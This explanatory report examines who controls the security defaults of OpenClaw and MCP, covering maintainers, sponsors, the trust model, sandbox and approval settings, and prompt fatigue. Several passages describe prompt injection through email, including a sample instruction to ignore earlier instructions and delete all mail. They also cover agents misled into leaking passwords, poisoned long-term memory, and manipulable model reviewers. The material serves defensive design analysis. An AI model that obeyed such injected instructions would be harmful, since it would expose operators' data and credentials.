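# Who sets the security defaults of open-source AI agent platforms built by many vendors

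## What a shared AI agent platform is, and who takes part in one

An AI agent platform is software that lets an AI model act through tools, accounts and files, together with the add-ons and interfaces people use with it. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can send a message, move a file or run a command. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it a task and a list of tools, carries out the action the model picks, reports the result back and repeats until the task ends. Some platforms belong to one company. Others are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code, and employees of competing companies often write it together. On these shared platforms, it is hard to say who chose the security defaults, which are the settings that apply unless a user changes them.

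### OpenClaw and the Model Context Protocol

OpenClaw has the fullest public record of any shared platform. It runs on the user's own computer or rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger, a developer working in Austria, began it as a weekend project and released it in November 2025 as Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Steinberger writes in OpenClaw's launch post that Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name, so the project became Moltbot in January 2026. It became OpenClaw on January 30, when the blog entry *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) reported the change. By then the project had over 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Steinberger wrote that it had outgrown what one person could maintain.

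Two weeks later OpenAI hired him. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would live in a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his site, steipete.me, that he was already working on the foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, went public in July 2026 with Red Hat, the business software company, as a founding member. The code changes quickly, so its defaults may change within months. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* release took in 1,186 pull requests (proposed code changes) and had 281 contributors, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) list version 2026.11.3 on 10 November.

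The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic built it to solve a problem its own teams had and released it in November 2024. A year later, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer a tool or data source through the standard, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), whose top tier of members includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike OpenClaw, MCP is a specification, so the people who write it can require or recommend safe default behaviour, but others have to build it. OpenClaw can both use MCP servers and act as one.

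### The seven parties

Seven kinds of party take part in a platform like OpenClaw. Most examples below come from the OpenClaw Foundation's announcement of its staff, donors and partners.

| Party | What it does | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Steward | Looks after the project without selling it | The OpenClaw Foundation, which employs staff and signs releases |
| Maintainers | Review proposed changes and decide which enter the code | Foundation staff, volunteers, and employees of companies such as Red Hat and Tencent |
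| Sponsors | Give money, computing power or staff time | The University of Michigan (the largest donor), OpenAI |
| Integrators | Package the platform or build it into their own product | NVIDIA with NemoClaw, Microsoft with Scout |
| Add-on authors | Write skills (mainly instructions for the agent) and plugins (code that extends the platform) | Anyone who publishes on ClawHub, the project's registry, or public catalogue |
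| Model providers | Train the model and usually run it on their own servers | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Operators | Install and run a copy | A person with a laptop, or a company's IT department |

Developers call the original project "upstream" and the versions and products that others build from it "downstream". A change made upstream can reach everyone who updates, while one made downstream reaches only the customers of that version unless the integrator offers it back and a maintainer accepts it.

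The categories overlap heavily. OpenAI gives money, supplies models and employs Steinberger, who, in the Foundation's words, "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". NVIDIA packages OpenClaw with its own Nemotron models and lends people to work on upstream security. Microsoft builds Scout on OpenClaw's code and contributes changes to that code. So readers can't tell much from a partner list about what each company can decide. Hermes Agent, the open-source rival that OpenClaw's maintainers most often compare with their own work, has a simpler arrangement, in which one venture-funded company, Nous Research, builds it.

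### One email, step by step

An operator might connect a Gmail inbox to OpenClaw to have the agent answer incoming email. A stranger who emails that inbox is not one of the seven parties.

Google's servers notify a small watcher program, which forwards the email to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's setup guide, *Gmail PubSub triggers*, describes two secret tokens. The watcher uses one to check that the notification is genuine, and OpenClaw uses the other to check that the text came from the watcher. The watcher also leaves out anything Gmail has filed as spam. The maintainers wrote these checks, and the operator sets them up by running a command. The checks don't verify who sent the email, so anyone who knows the address can send text to the agent.

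The email enters through the Gateway, the always-running control process that holds OpenClaw's connections, credentials and rules. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the Gateway by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and that it won't open to a network without a working login method. A new device that connects from elsewhere also needs explicit approval, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The maintainers wrote these strict defaults too.

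The Gateway then picks an agent to handle the email. The maintainers recommend using a separate mail-reading agent that runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent's actions can reach. The setup wizard does not create this agent, so these limits apply only if the operator has copied its configuration from the maintainers' guide.

The harness first assembles a prompt for the model. According to the maintainers' list in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the prompt includes the project's base instructions, the installed skills and some context files. The harness adds the email to these. Add-on authors therefore take part in this step, because their instructions appear alongside the stranger's words. In the project's early months, the harness added the body of an email as though the operator had typed it. A contributor, Mert Çiçekçi, wrote a fix that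 wraps outside text in a warning and looks for suspicious phrases; a description of the fix survives in a copy of OpenClaw's code. Çiçekçi's example was an email that orders the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and delete all mail. Text like this, which an agent wrongly treats as an instruction, is known as prompt injection. The wrapping makes prompt injection harder, but it still relies on the model to heed the warning.

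The prompt now goes to the model provider, unless the operator runs a model locally. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that emails and files may travel to an outside company without the user's explicit awareness. The operator chooses the model, and the maintainers advise using the best one available if the agent reads mail from strangers. Only the provider can train the model to resist hostile text. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, which sets out whom and what the project trusts, the maintainers assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. They rank the model last among their defences, after controls on who may talk to the agent and where it may act.

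The model answers with words or with a request to use a tool. The recommended mail reader is most tightly limited at this step, because the only tool it may use is a status check. It cannot open files, browse the web, run commands or reply to the email. It can only summarise the email. An operator who wants a reply has to take over or send the email to a more capable agent, and the maintainers tell operators to treat sending it on as a security decision.

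The second agent uses the shipped settings unless its operator has changed them. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host computer without waiting for a person or a checking program to approve them, and its sandbox is off. The maintainers openly say that they wrote both defaults, and they describe the missing approval prompt as intentional for a program that serves one trusted operator. An operator can turn approvals on, and the machine that runs the command then enforces them, according to OpenClaw's guide to the feature.

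To send a reply, the agent also needs a credential, here the login to the mail account. The Gateway can hide a protected secret from the model by giving the agent a placeholder and inserting the real value as the request leaves, as the maintainers explain in OpenClaw's overview for evaluators. This method does not cover every secret. IMDA found that, unless the operator has turned on sandboxing, the agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it and can therefore read the keys and tokens OpenClaw stores. The operator can limit the potential damage by giving the agent its own account with few permissions. How far those permissions can be restricted depends on whether the mail service, another outside party, offers logins with limited access.

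The final step is handling the result. In the recommended configuration, OpenClaw sends nothing automatically, so the operator has to turn on delivery and specify the channel and recipient. OpenClaw also saves a transcript of the run. IMDA points out that if a hostile sentence gets into the agent's long-term memory, it can influence later tasks and survive a restart.

Maintainers wrote almost every limit on this route, but some of the most protective ones (the sandbox, the short tool list and the separate reader) stay off until an operator turns them on.

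### Why the default matters more here

In most programs, a loose security setting does harm when an attacker finds a way in. An agent reads strangers' text as part of its ordinary work, so an attacker can reach it by sending an email. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, trace the danger to four properties: these agents take in untrusted content, carry on with tasks by themselves, accept extensions, and often run with access to files and credentials. They argue that each property is manageable alone but that the combination makes such agents "insecure by default". They argue from design and report no experiment, but email illustrates the mechanism, since a hidden instruction in a message that would spoil a chatbot's answer can make an agent hand over a password.

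Li and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, which involves no attacker. The agent misreads a vague request and does something irreversible with the user's full privileges. For example, "Answer this email" leaves unclear whether to copy in the other recipients and which attachments are fit to share. An approval prompt would catch a mistake about either before the email was sent, but a sandbox might not. This is one reason to consider each default separately.

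The Foundation claimed in its announcement that many of the people building things with OpenClaw had never written a line of code. It also claimed that 4.5 million new copies appear every week, but did not explain how it counts them. Even if the true number is far lower, a large share of operators probably cannot judge a sandbox setting and will keep the default.

The strictest setting is not necessarily the right default. The locked-down reader is safe largely because it cannot do what the operator asked for. OpenClaw's maintainers say they tuned the defaults for a person running the program alone, and IMDA accepts that an assistant needs some freedom and broad access to data to help. IMDA argues more narrowly that taking on the extra risk should be a deliberate decision, not the result of a default the user overlooked.

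Suppose a stranger's email tricks an OpenClaw agent into sending out a file of passwords that a sandbox would have kept from it. The maintainers could have shipped OpenClaw with the sandbox on. NVIDIA did add one to NemoClaw, which protects the people who install NemoClaw. A sponsor could have paid to make a sandbox easy enough to use that it could be on by default. The operator could have changed the setting but may never have heard of it. The power to set a safer default, the knowledge that it is needed, and the duty to set it can lie with different parties. An operator has complete control over one copy but often knows the least about the risk, while the maintainers have published the risk and left the sandbox off by default.

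## Establishing who has the power to change the defaults

You can find out who controls a default by tracing a change to it from the person who proposes it to the computer where it takes effect, and noting who could stop it along the way. Six questions cover most of that process.

1. Who can merge a change into the code? Look for a list of people with access, and for files that only named reviewers may approve.
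2. Who decides what goes into a release, and who signs it? Merged code doesn't always ship.
3. Who owns the name? An open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, but most people install whatever carries the familiar name.
4. Who employs the people who merge and release?
5. Who pays the steward, in money or in kind, and what would the project lose if that payer left?
6. Who can overrule whom? Bylaws may give an answer on paper. A past disagreement gives a better one.

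### Who merges and ships OpenClaw's code

OpenClaw's *Reports And Data* explains that the project's maintainers publish daily reports on their own activity, using data from GitHub and their Discord channels. In the report for 25 May, OpenClaw (2026) counted 45 people with access to its code repositories, and 23 of the entries give an employer or occupation. Of these 23 people, four are listed under the Foundation, three under Microsoft, two each under OpenAI, Atlassian and Tencent, and one under Red Hat. The other nine are community maintainers, including one whose entry reads "Regenerative agriculture farm". The list's "core staff" label doesn't show who pays a person, since the Microsoft and Red Hat employees have it too.

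Access is less evenly spread than employment. Steinberger, Vincent Koc of the Foundation and Jesse Merhi of Atlassian are tagged for security work, and Steinberger and Koc are also tagged for releases. Steinberger is the only one of the 23 with the "admin" tag. An administrator on GitHub can usually add or remove people and change the rules that protect the code. The list gives Steinberger's employer as the Foundation, although OpenAI had hired him three months earlier. Someone using the list to measure each company's influence would therefore count two people from OpenAI and leave out Steinberger, who has the most access.

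He also did much of the work that day, opening 148 of the 242 pull requests in the report. One day is a small sample, but it fits his title in OpenClaw's March 2026 contribution rules, "Benevolent Dictator", an open-source term for a founder who makes the final decisions.

The written limits on other maintainers are light. Under OpenClaw's *New Maintainer Guide* (2026), newcomers should not merge their own non-trivial changes without review, and should announce breaking changes to the other maintainers first. The guide ends by calling the project "voluntary, fun-first, informal". OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* lists changes that call for discussion, including new settings, changes to the setup process and anything related to security. Changing the value of an existing setting is not on the list, so a maintainer has to discuss it only if it looks like a security matter or the maintainer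 feels unsure. The list doesn't provide for a vote or name anyone to settle disagreements. Adding a new repository is the only item on it that needs an administrator's approval.

Maintainers may also let a bot called ClawSweeper merge some changes. OpenClaw's *Review And Validation* restricts this to "trusted, bounded" changes and warns maintainers not to use the bot as a substitute for their own judgment.

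Koc added a firmer check on 14 March 2026. The change, which appears in OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines* (2026), gave a security operations team ownership of sensitive files. The contribution rules let people edit those files only if a listed owner has asked for the change or is already reviewing it with them. If one of those files sets a default, the team has a chance to stop someone from carelessly loosening it.

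According to OpenClaw's *Security*, maintainers usually put security fixes straight into the main code without a pull request and keep the public description vague, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before users have the fix. The reason is sound, but the practice leaves outsiders without a record of who agreed and who objected. Steinberger also controls the status of each security advisory, the project's record of a reported flaw.

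Merging a change doesn't automatically deliver it to users. The maintainers can build a release from a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code that leaves out unfinished work. OpenClaw's *Release Branches* requires anyone who wants a fix in such a branch to tag Steinberger, so that the release operator can explicitly decide whether to include it. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, a release lead has to rule on every failed test and cannot publish a stable version while a required check is failing. The publishing system also rejects any version that lacks a verified signature.

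These controls make it hard to slip altered code into a release, but they do little to prevent a loose security default, because a looser setting that works as intended would pass tests of installation, upgrading and performance. The maintainers keep the instructions for handling release credentials private, which is an ordinary precaution, so outsiders can't check how many people hold the credentials.

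Version 2026.9.2 shows how much an outsider can learn from these records. Agents that share a Gateway can now read one another's conversations, including other users' transcripts, if they have the tools for it and the operator has not restricted them. In the upgrade note, OpenClaw warned operators to review this access before upgrading, but gave no reason for the new default and did not say who approved it. The code's history would normally show who merged the change. Maintainers probably had any argument over it in their own channel, and the guide for new maintainers forbids them to share anything from there.

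### Who holds the name, the money and the board seats

The Foundation holds the copyright, according to OpenClaw's August 2026 README. The project's MIT licence covers the code but grants no rights to the name. Whether the Foundation, Steinberger or someone else owns the trademark does not appear to be public. Owning a name can give a company considerable power over a project it has no role in running, as when a request from Anthropic's lawyers was enough to end this project's first name. The owner of "OpenClaw" could put similar pressure on companies by letting them use the name only if they keep certain default settings.

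In its launch announcement, OpenClaw names four major donors: Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, the University of Michigan and OpenAI. The August README instead lists OpenAI, GitHub, NVIDIA, Vercel, Blacksmith and Convex as sponsors. Only OpenAI is on both lists. The announcement calls the university the largest donor but gives no amounts.

OpenAI probably still has more leverage, because it supports the project in several ways. It pays for some of the computing power that runs models, supplied a tool for finding security flaws, and employs Steinberger as the head of Claw Labs, an internal team that works on "shared product improvements". The Foundation would have to replace money, computing power and perhaps its founder's working hours if OpenAI left, but mainly a donation and a research partner if the university did.

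Red Hat's position is less clear. In the first version of a blog post about the Foundation, Red Hat called itself a "founding member". The version dated 9 September, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026), used "sponsors" in its title and summary. The difference could matter, because members of a non-profit can sometimes elect its directors and sponsors normally can't. The later wording agrees with Steinberger's statement on X that the Foundation has "sponsors rather than owners". But the change may only be an editor's correction, and neither word establishes what rights Red Hat has. Red Hat's surest influence on the code is through Sally O'Malley, a Red Hat engineer and core maintainer.

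A non-profit has no shareholders, so final legal authority normally rests with its directors. The launch announcement does not list the directors. It is signed "Dave & Peter", for Dave Morin, a technology investor who sits on the board, and Steinberger. The Foundation may well have bylaws and conflict-of-interest rules, but neither appears to be public.

Other foundations publish their bylaws. The Rust Foundation's *Bylaws* begin with its legal purpose, chiefly to support the separate project that develops the Rust programming language. The Commonhaus Foundation, which looks after several open-source projects, has public bylaws and a policy for identifying, disclosing and managing personal and financial interests. A similar policy at OpenClaw would settle some practical questions, such as whether Steinberger would have to step aside if its Foundation were choosing a default model provider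 and OpenAI was a candidate.

US tax law gives outsiders another way to find out. As a 501(c)(3) charity, the Foundation must let the public inspect its application for tax exemption and its annual returns. A full return lists the directors and shows whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although the public copy can leave out donors' names. The Foundation's first return may not be due until 2027, but a regulator or a company that plans to build on OpenClaw could ask for the application now.

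The Foundation also convenes councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and enterprise deployment, where companies work on common standards. Its announcement gives these councils no formal power over the code. They could still affect defaults, because a company that helps decide how agents should identify themselves gives its input before maintainers see a pull request. Companies can also give input without sitting on a council, since the Foundation reports working day to day with more than 30 organisations in shared channels.

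### How the Agentic AI Foundation divides power over MCP

The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP in December 2025, has tiers of paid membership. It started with eight platinum, 18 gold and 23 silver members. Three of the platinum members (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) also contributed its founding projects. A governing board handles budgets and membership, while each project's maintainers make its technical decisions. If that division holds, paying for platinum membership does not give a company control over MCP's settings. A company could still influence those settings through an employee who is an MCP maintainer, so the maintainers' employers deserve more attention than the membership list.

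A change to MCP starts as a written public proposal. Maintainers discuss it, a small core group accepts or rejects it, and an accepted change goes into the next dated version of the specification. The companies that make AI applications and MCP servers then have to build it into their products.

According to Techzine's *Newly launched Agentic AI Foundation to take charge of MCP’s future*, Anthropic made the November 2025 security update mainly to raise a "fairly basic security level" and to add features such as support for complex workflows. Anthropic had created the protocol and was still issuing its security revisions a month before giving it away. But a stricter rule for applications could protect someone using ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot only once OpenAI or Microsoft had built it in.

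This last step gives the largest members a power that isn't part of the membership tiers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic can each stall a safer default by leaving it out of their own products. A proposal that passes despite one company's objection may still not reach that company's customers.

Techzine says the move to a foundation "truly guarantees neutrality". That seems too strong. The transfer gave MCP a new legal home, but Anthropic promised to keep supporting and advancing the protocol, and its engineers had the longest experience with it. The November update can't settle the question because it predates the foundation. A later security change that the other maintainers adopted and built despite opposition from Anthropic's maintainers would be much better evidence of neutrality.

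### Whether a neutral steward changes who decides

Red Hat makes the usual case for putting a project like OpenClaw in a foundation. When a single company backs popular software, other companies worry that it will tighten the licence or move free features into a paid version. A non-profit that holds the copyright makes both less likely. The Foundation names Linux, Apache and Mozilla as its models, and argues that such projects last because a neutral steward supports them.

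Competitors also watch one another, so a Microsoft or Tencent engineer with access to the code would have a fair chance of noticing a change that favoured OpenAI. The licence lets anyone take the code, so a company that dislikes the defaults can ship its own version, as NVIDIA does.

The argument is convincing about access to the code, but it has much less to do with who picks the default settings. OpenClaw could stay free and open for decades while one person decided whether its sandbox was on by default. A rival version with stricter defaults would protect the people who switched to it, but most users of the original would probably never hear of it.

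The opposing view is that a foundation can be neutral on paper while the main employer keeps control. For OpenClaw, this view depends almost entirely on Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, has administrator access, helps decide what each release includes and controls advisories. The number of maintainers each company employs doesn't support it, since Microsoft had three people on the May list and OpenAI also had three, counting Steinberger.

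He had the final say before OpenAI hired him and would probably keep it if he went to work elsewhere. Koc, who works for the Foundation, also has release duties, so OpenAI does not employ everyone who can release a version, though it does help fund the Foundation.

OpenAI could benefit from either looser or tighter defaults. Looser settings let agents do more, which may increase paid use of its models. Tighter settings reduce the risk of a serious incident, which would embarrass OpenAI because it employs OpenClaw's founder. The direction of a change is therefore weak evidence of who was behind it.

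Users also press maintainers to change the defaults. In interviews for GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), maintainers discussed the complaints they got when they tightened the limits on an agent's workspace and the risk of security incidents when they relaxed them. Steinberger called balancing convenience against a safe enough default "a hard game". So when maintainers loosen a setting, they may be responding to ordinary users rather than a sponsor. Either could have prompted the new access to other agents' conversations in version 2026.9.2.

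The most useful evidence would be a decision on which the parties had already stated different preferences. If an OpenAI engineer publicly objected to a stricter default, but the maintainers adopted it and kept it through later releases, that would be evidence of the Foundation's independence, especially if Steinberger had sided with his employer and lost. If the security team asked for a stricter default and Steinberger refused, that would show he can overrule the team. It would be evidence of OpenAI's influence only if the company had a stake in the outcome that he didn't share.

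If Steinberger left OpenAI and kept deciding OpenClaw's defaults as before, his authority would clearly be his own. If OpenAI's next choice to lead Claw Labs took over the administrator access, the authority would look much more like the company's. Nothing this clear seems to have happened publicly yet. For now, an adopter should assume that Steinberger has the last word on the defaults and treat OpenAI's ability to direct him as unknown.

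## Choosing the trust model and the default settings

The maintainers of an agent platform have to decide whom the software should trust before they choose any default, because a setting that is unsafe in an office full of strangers may be fine on one person's laptop. OpenClaw's maintainers have written down their decision, and most arguments about their defaults eventually refer to it.

### One trusted operator per Gateway

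OpenClaw's trust model has a single trust boundary around each Gateway. OpenClaw supports a Gateway that serves one operator or a team whose members trust one another, but not one shared with someone who might attack the other users. Anyone who can message an agent can use that agent's tools, and anyone who can edit the Gateway's configuration files counts as a trusted operator.

Suppose an accounting firm's agent can open the payroll folder, and the owner lets an intern message it to book meeting rooms. Unless the owner also restricts the agent's tools, the intern can ask it about salaries. If the agent answers, OpenClaw has worked as designed, because the owner put the intern inside the trust boundary by letting them message the agent. When users are not equally trusted, OpenClaw recommends running a second Gateway with its own credentials, ideally under a separate operating-system account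 or on another machine.

OpenClaw's roles and session ownership, which it calls "collaboration guardrails", help colleagues avoid interfering with one another's work, but the maintainers don't promise that they will stop a colleague who is trying to get round them. An administrator can give each teammate a named role that limits what that person's connection can do, and each shared session records who started it, who owns it and who has prompted the agent. The identifier attached to a session shows the Gateway which conversation a message belongs to, but doesn't prove who sent the message.

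A sandbox doesn't fully separate agents on the same Gateway either. By default, a sandboxed agent can see only its own session and any sessions started from it, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. If the firm sandboxed the intern's agent, it would help protect the owner's conversations from the intern, but the owner's agent could still read the intern's conversations.

The maintainers built shared sessions partly for themselves. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) explains that the team had no way to bring a colleague into a task without losing what the agent already knew. The post, written by the Foundation's community manager, encourages readers to go "multiplayer with your family or team". A family or a six-person team may well fit the trust model, but a company department often won't, because even people who work well together may have no legitimate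 reason to read one another's performance reviews.

One advantage of the single boundary is that an operator can understand it. To keep hostile users apart inside one program, the maintainers would have to add identity checks to every tool, file and memory store, and one missed check would break the separation. Running two Gateways takes more computing power and more work, but the operating system then keeps the users apart, as operating systems have done for decades. The wording of the trust model affects both the advice given to operators and which security reports the maintainers accept as real flaws.

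### The current defaults

The settings in this table apply to a new OpenClaw installation whose operator changes nothing.

| Setting | Default | Protection when on | Cost when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only network binding | On | Other computers cannot connect to the Gateway | Using the Gateway from another device takes extra setup |
| Login before any wider network access | Required | The Gateway won't open to a network without a working login method | The operator has to create and protect a password or token, or set up another login system |
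| Pairing of unknown senders | On | A stranger on a chat app cannot simply start giving the agent instructions | The operator has to approve each new person |
| Sandbox | Off | Limits the files, programs and networks that a misled agent can reach | Needs extra software, and some tasks fail until the operator grants access |
| Command approvals | Off | A person or a checking program can stop a command before it runs | Interrupts the operator and can hold up unattended work |
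| Limits on reading other agents' sessions | Off | Keeps one agent out of another's conversations | Agents cannot easily pick up one another's work |

The settings that control who can reach the agent are on by default, while those that control what it can do once someone has reached it are off. These priorities are reasonable if the main danger is a stranger contacting the agent. They help less when a trusted person forwards a document that contains hostile instructions, because pairing checks the sender and not the content.

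Pairing also depends on the chat service to identify senders correctly. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft catalogue of possible attacks on the platform, rates the risk from faked sender identities as medium because some services remain vulnerable to them. Pairing doesn't stop the stranger's email described earlier, since the Gmail route doesn't require the operator to approve the sender.

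When the sandbox is on, its default settings are strict. OpenClaw gives sandboxed commands no network connection, no administrator rights and no way to alter the system's own files. Operators can share more folders with the sandbox, but they cannot switch off its block on certain credential and system locations. If an operator explicitly sends a command to a sandbox but hasn't configured one, the command fails instead of running on the host computer. An operator who makes the effort to turn the sandbox on therefore gets good protection, though an agent with no network connection can't do much research or shopping.

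One newer default shows that a setting can be both convenient and safe. When another machine on the operator's private network requests to join a Gateway, the Gateway can log in to that machine over SSH, a standard method of secure remote access, and compare its cryptographic key with the one in the request. If the keys match exactly, the Gateway admits the machine without anyone's approval. This saves the operator a prompt, and the Gateway probably checks the key more carefully than the operator would by eye. The maintainers left this feature on by default, so people who want to approve every machine themselves have to turn it off.

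The defaults seem not to have changed during the autumn. Releasebot's copy of the notes for version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November, lists no new configuration options and no fixes that enable the sandbox or approvals. On the same day, the maintainers published 2026.9.37, a version of the software from the end of September with later security and reliability fixes. People who updated that day could therefore be running different generations of OpenClaw and would need to check the defaults of their own version.

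### Conflicting uses of the word "default"

An operator who looks up the sandbox setting in OpenClaw's draft threat model may get the wrong answer. Its diagram of where commands run has the label "Docker sandbox (default) or host (exec approvals)". Docker is a common program for running software in closed containers. Contrary to OpenClaw's other documentation, the label suggests that commands normally run in a sandbox and that commands run on the host computer wait for approval.

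The label most likely means that Docker is the default type of sandbox once an operator chooses to use one, but it may also be left over from an earlier design. Either way, the other pages are more reliable on this question because they state the shipped settings directly and repeatedly, while the threat model is a draft that refers readers to another file for the rules on reporting flaws. A later entry in the threat model is also evidence against its diagram, because it warns that skills run with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox.

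The same diagram marks "session isolation" as a trust boundary, but under the trust model, sessions on one Gateway are not a boundary between users. A company that relied on the diagram could put two departments on one Gateway and believe that OpenClaw was keeping them apart.

The maintainers also use "default" for a setting they recommend but do not ship. Under the heading "Recommended default", OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends "auto" for coding agents. In this mode, commands on an approved list run at once, and OpenClaw reviews other eligible commands, then allows them, refuses them or asks a person. OpenClaw ships in "full" mode, which skips ordinary approval, and an operator gets the stricter "auto" mode only by typing a command.

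OpenClaw offers three other modes for commands on the host. "Deny" blocks them all, "allowlist" silently refuses any command not on the list, and "ask" sends every unlisted command to a person.

The safest way to settle the matter is to check the installed copy. The command "openclaw sandbox explain" shows where an agent's commands will run, and "openclaw security audit" looks for risky settings. The audit does not warn about every loose default. For example, it lists the agents' access to one another's sessions only as information unless it finds signs that people with different levels of trust share the Gateway.

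### Version 2.0 and the single-user defence

The maintainers released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, nearly seven weeks after the previous release. It gave operators more ways to limit an agent and showed newcomers fewer settings. It contained roughly half of all the pull requests the maintainers had ever merged. According to Rudolph, they started with installation. They cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that people could reach a first conversation sooner and finish setting up by talking to the agent.

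The same release added four per-session permission modes, described in OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. A read-only session can read files in its own folder but cannot change them or run commands. A guarded session can also change those files, and a person reviews any command that is not on the approved list. In a workspace session, a model does most of that reviewing and a person is the fallback. A full-access session has no folder limit, and only administrators can grant it.

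These controls are useful, but they did not change the default settings. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, existing sessions without a mode keep the previous installation-wide setting. Someone who ran without approvals before the upgrade would therefore still run without them afterwards. The maintainers had a practical reason, since a sudden change could have stopped scheduled jobs that people relied on. OpenClaw also refers to a setting called "Default (Full Access)" that lets the agent make permitted changes to its own configuration without an approval prompt.

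Version 2.0 is most open to criticism for its default settings. The release made OpenClaw easier for people with little technical knowledge, who are also the least likely to look for a sandbox. A newcomer may connect an inbox before learning that the four modes exist. Li and colleagues had already listed permissive defaults among the ordinary software weaknesses that become more serious in an agent, because an agent can immediately use any access it receives.

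OpenClaw's general guidance is that someone who runs the program alone needs to do nothing, because "the defaults are tuned for you". This position has considerable merit, since a person who asks an agent to tidy the files on a laptop wants it to reach those files, and doesn't need protection from other users when there are none. In the OpenClaw post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger complains that most of the project's hardening deals with multi-user threats that most users never face. Some of it removed features from people whose single-machine setup had been fine.

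The single-user defence works well for the session-reading default but less well for the sandbox default, because even a lone operator's agent reads text from strangers, and a sandbox limits the damage when that text misleads the model. The defence also gets weaker as the project encourages families and teams to share a Gateway.

### Strict defaults and prompt fatigue

The argument for strict defaults is that many operators will keep whatever settings they are given. Warnings in the documentation mainly reach people who are already careful, so on this view the maintainers should choose the safer setting and let experts loosen it.

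The Foundation would find it hard to measure how many people change the defaults. An OpenClaw installation contacts the Foundation only to check for a new version, and the operator can turn that check off. This is good for privacy, but it leaves the maintainers no automatic way to learn how many sandboxes are on. They have to judge from complaints, which come mostly from people who noticed a setting.

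The main argument against strict defaults is that people stop reading approval prompts when an agent asks too often. OpenClaw's post *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* describes prompts arriving faster than anyone can read them. Within minutes, people switch to "YOLO mode", slang for letting the agent do everything, and by then they have learned to stop reading. The post gives no figures for how many people do this or how long they take, but the account is believable because people click through cookie notices in a similar way.

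An agent repairing a website might run 80 commands in an hour, 78 of which only list files or run tests. If the operator has to approve all 80, the two that matter look like the others. The draft threat model rates the risk that remains with approvals in place as high, because approvals depend on the user's judgment.

The maintainers plan to ask for approval less often and make each request more informative. A simple filter might recognise a command that deletes files but miss it when it is passed as text to another program. OpenClaw now inspects such inner commands in common cases and highlights them for the person deciding. Version 2.0 also lets an operator approve a recurring job once. That approval covers the exact command, and if the operator withdraws it, the next run needs new approval.

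Deciding when to ask for approval is harder. A fixed list of commands doesn't account for the user's task. For example, deleting a folder is normal if the user asked for a clean-up but alarming if they asked for a weather report. The maintainers are experimenting with approvals that take this context into account, and users of OpenAI's coding agent can already have a separate reviewer agent check actions for them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar option in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user in "auto mode".

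A model that reviews commands doesn't get tired, but it can be wrong, and under OpenClaw's own trust model, people should assume that models can be manipulated. When an automatic review fails or gives an unclear answer, version 2.0 passes the command to a person. A command that the reviewer confidently but wrongly approves would still run, so the reviewer is better suited to reducing the number of approval prompts than to replacing the sandbox.

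Prompt fatigue is a strong argument against requiring approval for every command, but a much weaker one against the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach without prompting anyone. The main objections to a default sandbox are that people may have to install Docker or a similar tool, and that some tasks will fail for reasons a beginner can't see. Some people would then turn the sandbox off, and others would give up on OpenClaw. The maintainers could reduce these problems by turning on the sandbox only when an agent starts to read material from strangers, for instance when the operator connects an inbox, so that people who never do this would notice no difference.

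### A hypothetical with 100,000 installations

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people install an agent platform with one protective setting, and anyone who has it off is unprotected. The table shows how many installations are unprotected when the setting is on by default and when it is off by default, if the same share of people change it in each case.

| Share of operators who change the default | Unprotected if the protection starts off | Unprotected if the protection starts on |
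|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

When few users change the default, the maintainers' choice determines the setting on almost all installations. If 5% of users change it, reversing the default protects another 90,000 installations. If 50% change it, reversing the default changes which people are protected but not the total.

However, the two shares are unlikely to be equal, because people have a reason to turn off a protection that annoys them, but nothing reminds them to turn on one that is missing. Let *a* be the share who turn the protection on when it starts off, and *b* the share who turn it off when it starts on. The loose default leaves 100,000 × (1 − *a*) installations unprotected, and the strict default leaves 100,000 × *b*. The strict default therefore leaves fewer unprotected whenever *a* + *b* is less than 1. If only 5%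 of people would turn the protection on, the strict default protects more installations as long as fewer than 95% turn it off.

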